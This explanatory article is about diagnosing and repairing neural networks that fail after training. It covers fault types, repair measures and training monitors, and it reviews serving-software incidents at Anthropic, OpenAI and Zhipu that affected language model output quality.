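# Debugging neural networks that fail after training: diagnosis, repair and the lack of a standard method

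## What a failure after training is, and what counts as repairing it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large set of numbers, called its weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the program does its task well on a collection of examples. Classifiers that name the object in a photograph and the language models behind chatbots are both neural networks. A network can finish training without any sign of trouble and still fail in use. For example, it might confuse two kinds of animal or repeat one sentence until it reaches its length limit. Debugging a network after training means finding out why it fails and then changing something to stop the failure, preferably without causing new ones.

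### How a network computes, and why there is no line of code to blame

*Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. An image enters as a list of numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel. The first layer has 16 units, and each unit multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. Ink on a pixel raises the total if that pixel's weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative, so each unit responds to some pattern of strokes. The second layer uses its own weights to combine the 16 results into a score for each of the ten digits, and the digit with the highest score is the answer. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every image, while the weights stay the same.

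Training usually starts from random weights. The network produces an answer for each example, and a formula called the loss measures how far that answer is from the right one. The training program then uses calculus to find the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates form the gradient. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and running the network on new inputs is called inference. Language models work the same way but have far more layers and weights. They take text as input and give a score to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

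In an ordinary program, a programmer can eventually trace a wrong result to particular lines of source code. *DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) says that repairing neural networks remains an open problem because they lack such explicit structure. A network's source code only specifies the multiplying and adding, and is the same whether the network works or not. The difference lies in the weights, and there is generally no single weight that stands for a rule such as "a seven has a bar across the top".

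The healthy digit classifier reads 98% of 600 test digits correctly. Faro and colleagues then mirrored the stroke patterns of six first-layer units, which alone lowers accuracy to 68%, and fed the outputs of those units into the wrong slots of the second layer, which alone lowers it to 63%. With both faults in place, undoing either one recovers almost no accuracy, so somebody who corrected the mirrored units might reasonably conclude that the trouble was elsewhere. These faults were planted, and were chosen because they resist partial fixes. Natural faults need not be so hard to repair, but nothing in a network's construction prevents them from being so.

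In work on language models, "post-training" is a further stage of training that changes the weights. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report, explains the term as the refinement of models for specific tasks after their initial training. Here, a failure after training means wrong or unwanted behaviour in a network that has finished both initial training and any post-training.

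### Symptom, fault, repair

The symptom of a failure is what a user sees, and the fault is its cause. Very different faults can produce the same symptom. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, tends to repeat the same few lines while reasoning and never reach an answer. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reports that another language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, traced these loops to a problem in Qwen's weights and mostly fixed them by changing 0.016% of the weights. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also complained that the model had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to a bug in the surrounding software, so editing the weights would have been the wrong response. On every turn, the bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation,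 leaving the model with less and less record of why it had chosen its steps.

A repair, in the strict sense, removes the fault. Yu and colleagues borrow software engineering's distinction between repair and "healing", which restores normal operation while the program runs, without changing the source code. Much of what people do to correct language models is closer to healing. For example, an extra instruction in the prompt can suppress an unwanted behavior without changing the weights, and the behavior may return when someone removes the instruction.

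### Where the fault can lie

*In the software around the model.* The Claude Code bug belongs here, and so do plainer mistakes in how a program prepares a network's inputs or reads its outputs. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, list several for vision models, such as images arriving with their colour channels in a different order, or the receiving program reading the coordinates of a detected object's box in a different order from the one the model uses. The model still runs and its outputs look plausible, but the loss in accuracy ranges from a few points to total. The obvious remedy is to correct the software. Where that is impossible, an engineer can sometimes compensate inside the network, even though the fault lies outside it. If red and blue are swapped in the input, swapping the corresponding weights of the first layer cancels the error exactly.

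Some failures come from weights damaged after training. Engineers often train a network in one software framework, then convert it to run in another. The converter can, for instance, store a block of weights with its axes in the wrong order. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 resolved problem reports about two widely used converters and found that 33% of the failures concerned models that behaved incorrectly after conversion. Many of the other reports were about crashes, which are easier to notice. When conversion damages the weights, a correct version exists, or existed, so the best remedy is to convert again or undo the transformation.

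Some failures come from a pattern the network wrongly learned from the data. The training program worked as intended, but the examples were at fault. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno, Pradier and colleagues, 2022) lists wrong labels, poor-quality inputs and groups that are too rare in the data. Yu and colleagues are more concerned with a mismatch between the training examples and the conditions of use, such as weather, blur or camera noise. Such failures can be repaired by removing the harmful examples and cancelling their effect on the weights, or by adding better examples and training further.

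Some networks fail because they never acquired the ability in question. Takehi and colleagues also tried to have Astra improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller language model, but Astra achieved no meaningful improvement. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) compares this case with Qwen's. Qwen looped, and its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1% when the loops were reduced. Gemma rarely loops, so there was no such obstacle to remove. A missing ability calls for more training or a larger network, and arguably isn't a fault at all. But a wrong answer looks the same whether the ability is missing or obstructed, so nobody could have told from Qwen's score of 7.9% that it had the ability.

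A failure can also be an unwanted behaviour learned in later training. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. One scoring rule, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, gave higher marks to answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit then spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI removed the rule and filtered the training data, which addresses the cause in future models. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so the company added an instruction against goblins to its prompt in the programming tool Codex. That instruction is healing, meant to suppress the behaviour without removing its cause.

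These kinds of failure overlap. If a classifier fails in fog because all its training photographs were taken on clear days, one could say either that it learned a pattern that doesn't hold in fog or that it never learned to classify foggy images. Researchers also disagree about which kind matters most. Li and colleagues begin by claiming that a trained vision model rarely fails in deployment because its weights are bad, while Tanno and colleagues write that undesirable behaviour commonly stems from defects in the training data. Both claims are premises, and each fits the faults that the group set out to repair. It helps to identify the kind of fault before choosing a remedy, because the wrong remedy can take a lot of work and leave the fault in place.

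### The repair problem

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes program repair, which changes source code, from model repair, which changes a trained network's weights. A tool that finds and corrects a bad setting in the training code is doing program repair. It has the advantage of working during training, when more signals are available. Model repair starts from a finished network and a list of its mistakes.

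Tanno and colleagues give model repair a form that recurs in later work. Let f be the network as it stands and f′ the network after the repair. The failure set F contains inputs x, each with its correct answer y, on which the network is wrong: f(x) ≠ y. The repair has to meet three conditions:

- On the failure set, f′(x) = y.
- On similar inputs that nobody has collected yet, f′(x) = y as well.
- On the remaining inputs, f′ performs about as well as f did.

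Tanno and colleagues compare this to medical treatment, which should cure a specific complaint and leave the healthy parts alone. Some of the conditions are trivial to meet on their own. A lookup table of corrected answers, placed in front of the network, satisfies the first, and doing nothing satisfies the last. The difficulty is in meeting the second without giving up the third, and the word "similar" in the second is undefined. Suppose a classifier mislabels twenty photographs of dogs in fog. The similar inputs might be all dogs in fog, all photographs in fog, or all photographs with low contrast. The failure set alone isn't enough to determine which, and a repair aimed at the wrong group will fix the twenty photographs and little else.

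The third condition can also be read loosely or strictly. Tanno and colleagues ask for a similar level of performance, which would allow a repair to lose ten correct answers if it gained ten others. *PRUNE* (2025), a later repair method, has the stricter goal of changing predictions as little as possible on data that needs no repair.

That stricter goal is one reason to repair the network rather than train a new one. Retraining is expensive, and Tanno and colleagues add that the new network may differ drastically from the one being fixed. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If those disagreements are split equally between gains and losses, replacing one classifier with the other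 turns about 5% of all answers from right to wrong without changing the accuracy.

### Three measures, and one example

Researchers mostly judge repairs by three numbers besides plain accuracy.

The *repair rate* is the share of previously wrong answers that are right after the repair. The formula in the paper by You and colleagues divides by the number of all test inputs, but their results make sense only as shares of the wrong ones. They report repair rates above 20% for a digit classifier with 97.9% accuracy, which leaves only 2.1% of inputs to repair.

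Yan and colleagues introduced the *negative flip rate* for cases where a new model replaces an old one. It is the fraction of all test inputs that are regressions, meaning the old model answered them correctly and the new one answers them incorrectly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that researchers now also apply it to new versions of language models.

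*Recovery* is the share of lost performance that a repair wins back:

recovery = (repaired score − faulty score) / (original score − faulty score)

Take a network that gets 100 of 1,000 test inputs wrong. A repair corrects 30 of those and breaks 10 answers that were right.

| | Right after the repair | Wrong after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Right before (900) | 890 | 10 |
| Wrong before (100) | 30 | 70 |

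Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The repair rate is 30 out of 100, or 30%, and the negative flip rate is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. The repair broke one answer for every three it fixed, but comparing the two percentages makes it look better than that because they have different denominators.

Accuracy alone would not show any of this. A repair that fixes 20 answers and breaks none also ends at 92%, and so does one that fixes 90 and breaks 70. The last has by far the best repair rate, 90%, but a negative flip rate of 7%. Which repair is preferable depends on how much harm a new mistake does. In an example from You and colleagues, doctors who have grown used to a diagnostic system may not recognise the new errors of an updated version, and may still trust it where it used to be reliable.

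Measuring recovery also requires the network's accuracy before the fault. If the network in the example scored 96% before a faulty conversion brought it down to 90%, the repair has recovered 2 of the 6 lost points, or 33%. The value is negative when an attempted repair makes the network worse, and it exceeds 100% when the network ends up better than the original. The cut-off for success is a convention. Faro and colleagues count a network as repaired from 75% recovery, and Li and colleagues from 80%. Both groups score what the network does and don't require every weight to return to its old value. This is sensible because rearranging a network's units along with their connections doesn't change the function it computes.

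But recovery can be measured only when there was a healthy original to compare with, as with damaged weights and faults that researchers plant on purpose. A network that learned the wrong pattern from the start never had a better score, so people repairing it have to rely on the repair rate and the negative flip rate.

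## Why failures during training have better tools

Many networks fail during training. The loss may stop falling or oscillate, or the gradients may shrink until most weights barely move. Software can detect these signs, link them to likely mistakes in the training program and propose a change. A trained network that mislabels dogs in fog gives no such signs, so whoever debugs it starts with much less information.

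### What a training monitor does

AutoTrainer, a 2021 tool, detects training problems and repairs them. It starts a training run and records the loss, the accuracy and every unit's gradients. At regular intervals, it compares these records with definitions of five common problems (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, *AUTOTRAINER*).

Gradients can become too small or too large because the training program calculates them backwards, from the last layer to the first, and multiplies by another factor at each layer. If every factor is 0.5, a gradient shrinks to about a millionth of its size over 20 layers, and the early layers hardly learn. If every factor is 1.5, it grows more than 3,000-fold over the same distance, and the weights make huge, useless jumps. Many networks also pass each unit's total through a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.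 If a unit's total is negative for every example, its gradient is also zero, so the unit is called "dead" and will probably never recover.

| Problem | Sign in the records | Changes AutoTrainer can make |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing gradient | Gradients shrink from layer to layer and are close to zero near the input | Add batch normalisation; change the activation function |
| Exploding gradient | Gradients grow from layer to layer or stop being valid numbers | The same two, or cap the gradients |
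| Dying ReLU | A large share of units has had zero gradient in recent steps | Add batch normalisation; change the activation function or the starting weights |
| Oscillating loss | Large swings are frequent | Change the starting weights, batch size, learning rate or optimiser |
| Slow convergence | Accuracy hardly changes from one check to the next | Change the starting weights, learning rate or optimiser |

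An activation function, such as ReLU, is the function a layer applies to each unit's total input. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard range. The learning rate sets the size of the training steps, and the optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into those steps.

When the records match a definition, AutoTrainer makes one of the listed changes and continues training. If the same problem comes back, it makes the next change. If a different problem appears, it treats the old one as solved and works on the new one. When it runs out of changes, it gives the developer the full log.

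Zhang and colleagues collected 495 models, 262 of which had problems. AutoTrainer detected all 316 problems without a false alarm and removed 309 of them. The repaired models' average accuracy rose from 32% to 80%, and training took a little over twice as long. However, "removed" means only that the symptom disappeared, and the accuracy of one model counted as repaired fell from 85.3% to 84.7%. *An Automated Monitoring and Repairing System for DNN Training* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version that covers eight problems, including unsuitable loss functions and improperly scaled input data.

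AutoTrainer changes settings until a symptom goes away, without having to locate the line of code responsible. The tool in *DeepDiagnosis* (Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues, 2022) is meant to locate the fault as well. It checks for eight symptoms, mostly with fixed thresholds. For example, it reports dead units when more than 70% of a layer's units output zero, and a vanishing gradient when the gradient's average size falls below one ten-millionth. A decision tree with 24 rules then maps the symptom, the layer and the stage of the calculation to one of seven suggestions, such as changing the loss function or the learning rate.

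One example is a program that a developer posted on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The network had to choose between two classes, and the developer had applied a function called softmax to its single output. Softmax rescales a layer's outputs to add up to 1, so a single output is always 1, whatever the input. The program ran, but the network could not learn. DeepDiagnosis found a numerical error in the weight updates of layer 7 and, after 35 seconds, correctly recommended changing the activation function in layer 8. AutoTrainer detected dying ReLU units in the same program and spent eight minutes on changes that didn't help.

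DeepDiagnosis grew out of DeepLocalize, an earlier tool that could locate faults but not suggest changes. Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021) tested DeepLocalize on 40 buggy programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. It detected 34 of the bugs and located 21. Keras already had checks that stop a run when the loss becomes invalid or when the loss or accuracy stops improving. The best of these detected 32 bugs, but none of the checks located any. So even very simple checks can detect that training has gone wrong, and DeepLocalize mainly added the ability to locate the fault.

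### How the monitors do on other people's faults

The monitors do much worse on faults that their developers didn't collect. Wardat and colleagues ran DeepDiagnosis on 53 buggy programs, mostly from Stack Overflow and GitHub. It recognised 46 as buggy, located the fault in 34 and suggested a correct change for 28. On the same programs, AutoTrainer recognised 24 and repaired 16, far below the 98% it achieved on its own collection. DeepDiagnosis recognised only 138 of 203 faulty models from that collection.

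*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared four existing tools, including DeepDiagnosis, with GPT-4, now an old language model. The tests used 13 planted faults and nine real cases from Stack Overflow, some with several faults. GPT-4 received the source code and a short description of the task, and did not run the training. On average it identified 84% of the faults in a program, against 15% to 31% for the existing tools. It identified every planted fault and 62% of the real ones. Like the other tools, it also reported many things that were not on the list of known faults.

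Some of those extra suggestions were good. Kim and colleagues searched for other changes that would work at least as well as the known fix, and found an average of 69 per planted fault and 28 per real one. When they counted these alternatives as correct too, GPT-4's average rose to 91% and that of the best existing tool to 61%. They then tested repair on 30 faults. AutoTrainer, which could not handle nine of the programs, significantly improved 10. Trying settings at random improved 17, and GPT-4 improved 28.

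A language model probably does well here because training programs are short, their mistakes are often common ones, and the internet has many similar programs. The test was also easy in some ways. Kim and colleagues describe most of the available real faults as simplistic, and many of the models as toy examples. They could use only nine of the 58 faults from an earlier collection, after discarding those they could not reproduce and those whose fix brought no significant improvement.

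A newer dataset, described in *Deep4ge* (Jahan, July 2026), addresses the shortage of test material. Jahan corrected 59 programs from Stack Overflow, then planted faults in them using 27 kinds of code change. The dataset contains 14,227 training runs, of which 9,845 are faulty. The faults fall into seven categories, including the loss function, the starting weights and the layers. Each run has 30 measurements for every epoch (one pass through the training data).

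Jahan also trained simple classifiers to tell faulty runs from healthy ones. The better one scored 0.227 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Jahan didn't tune the classifiers, so better methods will probably beat this. The test was also stricter than many earlier ones, because no program appeared in both the training data and the test data. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) explains that without this separation, a classifier can learn to recognise programs instead of faults, because every program leaves its own pattern in the measurements.

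The monitors are therefore weaker than their makers' own tests suggest. Still, they can get from a symptom to a testable change without human help, which no tool for finished networks can do.

### Why a finished network is harder to diagnose

During training, the program has the correct answer to every example and uses it to calculate a loss and gradients at every step. In ordinary use, nobody supplies the correct answer, so there is no loss to monitor. A wrong answer also produces no error message, because the network still gives a result of the expected form.

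The training history may also be missing if nobody saved it. Deep4ge gives a rough idea of how much that matters. When the same kind of classifier was given only the measurements from the last epoch, its score for detecting faults fell from 0.227 to 0.150. Even those measurements include gradients and losses, which someone with only the finished weights would have to recalculate from suitable data.

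Training also has a simple standard of success, since the loss should go down. Deciding whether a finished network is faulty is much harder. Wardat, Le and Rajan point out that one wrong output proves a bug in an ordinary program but not in a network, because nobody can guarantee that a network will always be right. A digit classifier with 98% accuracy will misread two digits in a hundred, and this may be the best that its design allows. Before looking for a cause, someone has to decide which errors are unacceptable, and the people who built the network often didn't write that down.

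Failures during and after training can both have many causes. Dead units can come from a bad learning rate, a large negative bias or poor starting weights. DeepDiagnosis begins with the most frequent cause, which is workable because a developer can change one setting, train again and see whether the symptom has gone. A finished network has more possible causes to check. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, place them in the program, the software framework and the training data. Checking whether the data is at fault may mean collecting new examples and training from the start.

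One good rerun doesn't prove that a change worked, because results can vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues trained one 34-layer digit classifier 100 times with the same settings, and the dying ReLU problem appeared in 80 of the runs. Average accuracy was 11% in those runs and 85% in the other 20. A developer can repeat the training of a network this small, but even one repetition may be infeasible with a large language model, and much of the advantage of rerunning is then lost.

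Some faults also leave training looking healthy. DeepDiagnosis missed two programs in which the developer had probably tested the network on some of its own training examples, so accuracy was high and there was no symptom. In Deep4ge, faults in the layers, in the optimiser and in the settings meant to prevent memorisation produced loss curves close to those of correct programs. Training also looks healthy in many of the failures that appear only in use. When OpenAI's models learned to mention goblins, their training scores were improving, and none of the checks in the table above would have detected a problem.

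*DeepFD* (2022), which introduces another tool for locating training faults, argues that adjusting a finished network's weights can hide the real cause, such as an unsuitable loss function. A developer who is happy with the adjusted network may never look for the mistake, which will still be there at the next training run. This is a good reason to check the training program first. Checking the program is less useful when a developer has downloaded a finished model without its program or data, or when the program worked correctly but the training examples were bad.

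### Whether later failures get less research

Researchers don't seem to have neglected finished networks. When Zhang and colleagues introduced AutoTrainer, they complained that existing debugging tools either worked only after training or merely collected logs. In a 2023 abstract for ICST, a software-testing conference, Kim, Humbatova and three others wrote that testing and robustness had received a lot of attention, but that there had been "relatively little effort" to help developers with design and training. By 2025, You and colleagues could compare sixteen methods for fixing models.

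Morovati and colleagues see a different gap. They say researchers have worked more on testing networks than on locating faults. A test can show that a network fails on dark photographs without showing why.

The field seems to lack realistic tests and evidence from large models. According to the ICST abstract, every repair technique in the comparison failed on the larger and more complicated models, and even these were image and text classifiers small enough for researchers to train many times over. Deep4ge leaves out transformers, the design behind today's language models. This affects the training monitors too, so their good results don't show that they would work on the networks people now use most.

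Adoption is also a problem. For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and gave each the same imaginary case. An intern had used photographs from the web to build a network that would tell blind people which room they were in, and the practitioner had to decide whether it was ready. The web photographs were bright and professional, but users would take their own pictures at home. Only two participants, both very experienced with image models, raised the problem of such differences. Three quarters of those with medium or high experience discussed looking for hidden failures only when the interviewer brought it up.

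Most of the 18 practitioners did not know the research on debugging networks, and the group followed no common procedure. They usually began with the errors they could see, for instance in a table showing which rooms the network mistook for others. Balayn and colleagues think practitioners need more guidance and tools that cover more kinds of failure, but they don't recommend one standard process because so much depends on how the network is used.

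Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, found that existing tools mainly help people build and train networks, and do less to explain unexpected behaviour afterwards. Their interviewees often printed intermediate values, wrote their own scripts or inspected results by hand. One interviewee's network did badly on names associated with a particular ethnicity, so they found more data with such names and retrained it. The study is preliminary and based on only four interviews, all with academic researchers. One of them already preferred to ask ChatGPT for debugging code, and habits may well have changed further since.

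Better tools would not settle when to stop debugging. The practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study weighed accuracy against other concerns, such as whether the network used sensible features of the image. One stopped checking those features once accuracy was high enough. None could say precisely how to judge how serious a failure was, or when a trade-off between failures was acceptable.

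## Checking whether the model or the software around it is at fault

It makes sense to check the software that runs a model before looking for a fault in its weights. A language model only turns a list of tokens into scores. Other programs build that list from the user's text, spread the calculation over many chips, use the scores to pick each next token, and turn the tokens back into text. A mistake in any of these programs can look like a bad model, and engineers can find it without understanding what the weights do.

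Skipping this check can also lead an engineer to edit the weights to make up for a software mistake, which leaves the network dependent on that mistake. For instance, if the software swaps the red and blue channels of the input images, swapping the corresponding weights works only until a colleague corrects the input.

### Reproducing the failure

There is no standard procedure, but the engineers in the incidents below did most of the following, and this order avoids wasted work:

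1. Save the exact input, the settings, and the versions of the model and the software. For a language model, the exact input is the list of tokens that reached the network, including hidden instructions and earlier turns of the conversation.
2. Run the same input again, many times if necessary. If a failure occurs in 4 of 10,000 requests, it takes about 7,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.
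3. Run the input on a setup that works, such as the developer's reference implementation or the version in use before the complaints began. If the same weights reliably give good answers there, the weights are not at fault.
4. Change one thing at a time until the failure disappears: the preparation of the input, the prompt template, the numerical precision, the hardware and the sampling settings.
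5. Suspect the weights only if the failure survives all of this.

The prompt template is the fixed format that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. A model trained with one format may do badly with another. Numerical precision is how many digits the computer keeps for each number, which engineers often reduce to save memory and time. Sampling settings control how the software picks a token from the model's scores.

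A change may stop a failure without correcting its cause, which is healing rather than repair. For instance, a sampling rule that penalises repetition may stop loops like Qwen's, which came from the weights. It helps to check whether the changed part was at fault.

### Why the same input can give different answers

Language models usually pick each token at random, with better odds for higher-scoring tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same input often produces different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token and the answer should not vary.

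The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it begins with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it begins with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order can still change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different totals.

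Thinking Machines traced the variation in the order of additions to batching, in which a server handles requests from many users together. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics chip can do all the additions for its share of the results. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add up the partial totals. The order therefore depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a user can neither see nor control. The same chip gets exactly the same result every time it repeats the same matrix multiplication (the main operation in a network), so the variation doesn't come from cores finishing their work at unpredictable times, as many people assume.

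The company measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large language model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two answers differ by one token, the model generates the rest of each from different text, so they can become more different.

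The company then replaced the addition routines with ones that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower: in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal routines, 55 seconds with the first version of the new ones and 42 seconds with an improved version. That is a large slowdown for a busy service, but an engineer can switch to the new routines just for debugging.

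Without such routines, an engineer judging a change has to run the old and new versions many times and compare how often each fails. A different answer on a second run isn't necessarily a sign of a fault, since "Queens, New York" and "New York City" can both be correct answers to the same question.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three bugs in the serving software that overlapped in time.

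The first bug appeared on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model began going to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

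The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so an English answer could contain a Thai word, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected two larger models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic doesn't say what percentage of requests this bug or the next one affected.

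The third bug involved how the software finds the most probable tokens before picking one. On TPUs, it used a fast, approximate search. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes went missing, and they added a workaround. They later found that the cause seemed to be a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, which meant that different steps could rank different tokens as the most probable. In late August they corrected this and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault in the approximate search, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. Whether this failure appeared depended on which operations ran before or after the search and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

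Anthropic confirmed the third bug in Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and later found user reports about Opus 3 that matched it. Engineers couldn't reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there too. They also switched to an exact search, which had become fast enough to use.

The company's usual tests had missed these bugs. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a wrong token may not change a test score, and the scores were noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The complaints seemed inconsistent because each bug had its own symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic.

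Persistent complaints led to an investigation in late August, and specific examples from users helped engineers separate the three bugs. The incident ended on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared, according to Anthropic's public log, *Model output quality* (2025). The company then promised tests that better distinguish working installations from broken ones, and continuous testing on the servers customers use.

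### Codex, and the incidents of 2026

OpenAI received similar complaints about its programming tool Codex in autumn 2025 but didn't find one large cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the search. The Codex team removed more than 60 switches for optional features to reduce the number of possible causes, and OpenAI's staff had to use the same setup as customers. The team also tested each type of hardware and every recent version of the program. Engineers compared the raw tokens that software versions from several months sent to the model and found two extra line breaks, which turned out not to matter.

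The team did find several smaller problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so they stopped using it. A bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model can choose made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also replaces a long conversation with a summary when it runs out of room, and in tests, results got worse as the summaries accumulated.

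Even this search missed a bug. A release of 1 October 2025 had started to remove a setting that programs use to find their shared libraries, so programs launched by Codex could load the wrong libraries and become very slow, often without a clear error message. Fitch, an outside developer, reported the cause and a way to reproduce it on 8 January 2026, and the fix followed the next day (Fitch, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*). The bug may explain some of the long waits that users had reported, although Tibo mentions only the model's tendency to retry tasks with longer time limits.

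In spring 2026, users complained about Claude again, as *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported nine days before Anthropic published its explanation. Anthropic quickly established that its API, through which other companies' programs reach the models, was working normally. This suggested the fault was in products such as Claude Code, where the company found the bug that deleted earlier reasoning. An unrelated change to the display had hidden the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version, and finding the cause took more than a week.

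Two deliberate changes had also made Claude Code worse. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, and users disliked the result. In April, it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before every conversation, to limit the length of answers. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. Engineers then removed lines of the prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found that the new limits lowered the score on one test by 3%.

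Users who gave long programming tasks to GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, sometimes got garbled text, rare characters or endless repetition. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's own account, says that engineers could not reproduce this on their own machines and took that as a sign that the model was not the main cause. They then simulated heavy traffic, which produced 3 to 5 failures per 10,000 requests. The simulation is better evidence than the failure to reproduce the problem, because a few hundred runs would probably all succeed at that rate even if the weights were at fault.

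While a model generates text, the server stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in memory called the KV cache. Zhipu used one group of machines to process prompts and fill the cache, and another to generate the answers. When a request stopped early, the second group could reassign its memory to a new request while the first group was still writing old data there. The engineers made the second group wait for confirmation that the memory was free, and the failure rate fell from over 0.001% to below 0.0003%. Both rates are far below the one in the simulation, presumably because the simulated traffic was unusually heavy. A second bug let the software read stored data before it had finished loading.

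Zhipu also found a way to detect bad answers without knowing the right ones. To save time, a fast method drafts several tokens ahead and the main model keeps only those that pass its check. Few drafted tokens pass when the text is garbled, and nearly all pass when it repeats itself. The server now stops an answer if the accepted runs are shorter than 1.4 tokens once the answer is longer than 128 tokens, or if more than 96% of drafted tokens pass. Loops that come from the weights may also trigger these limits, so they detect a failure without showing whether the model or the software caused it.

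Some answers from a later model, GLM-5.3, contained parts of other customers' earlier requests, according to a Czech news item, AbcLinuxu's *Některé odpovědi modelu GLM-5.3 obsahovaly části dat z předchozích požadavků jiných zákazníků*. A model's weights don't change while it is running, so they can't have picked up this text from those requests. Such a leak is strong evidence of a fault in the serving software.

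### What the symptoms suggest

| Possible fault | How it tends to show itself | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Requests going to the wrong server | Some users get bad answers repeatedly, others none | Compare failure rates by server |
| Error in picking tokens | Foreign words or syntax errors in otherwise good answers | Undo recent changes to sampling; use an exact search |
| Mix-up in the server's memory | Garbled text, repetition or a stranger's data, mainly under heavy load | Repeat the requests under simulated load |
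| Different order of additions | Wording varies between runs, usually without harm | Fix the order of additions |
| Lost or summarised conversation | The model forgets its reasons or repeats steps in long sessions | Read the full request; start a new conversation |
| Harmful prompt or default setting | Slightly worse results for everyone who uses one product | Remove prompt lines one at a time; restore the old setting |
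| Mistake in preparing the input | Consistently low accuracy, with plausible outputs | Compare the prepared input with the reference version's |
| Fault in the weights | The same failure in every correct setup | Repeat the test on the reference implementation |

These signs are only a starting point, because one symptom, such as repetition, can come from several of these faults.

### Checking from outside

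A developer who uses someone else's model through an API can't inspect the weights or control the batches, but can still check a lot. The easiest check is to save the complete request that a product sends. In the Claude Code bug, every affected request included an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning, so the fault was visible in the requests. Fitch also found the Codex bug without access to the model, because OpenAI publishes the code of the program that runs on users' computers.

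Sending the same request by another route also helps locate the fault. If a model does well through the API and badly in a product, the product is more likely at fault. It is also useful to compare responses from another company that offers the same model. Two of Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms, and the first affected only a tiny share of requests there.

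Developers who download a model's weights and run it themselves can sometimes compare its answers with those from the company's own service. Zhipu's page for *GLM-5*, for example, offers both the weights and access to the service. If only the developers' own copy gives bad answers, they should check their template, precision and server settings first. The comparison isn't perfect, since Zhipu's service had bugs of its own.

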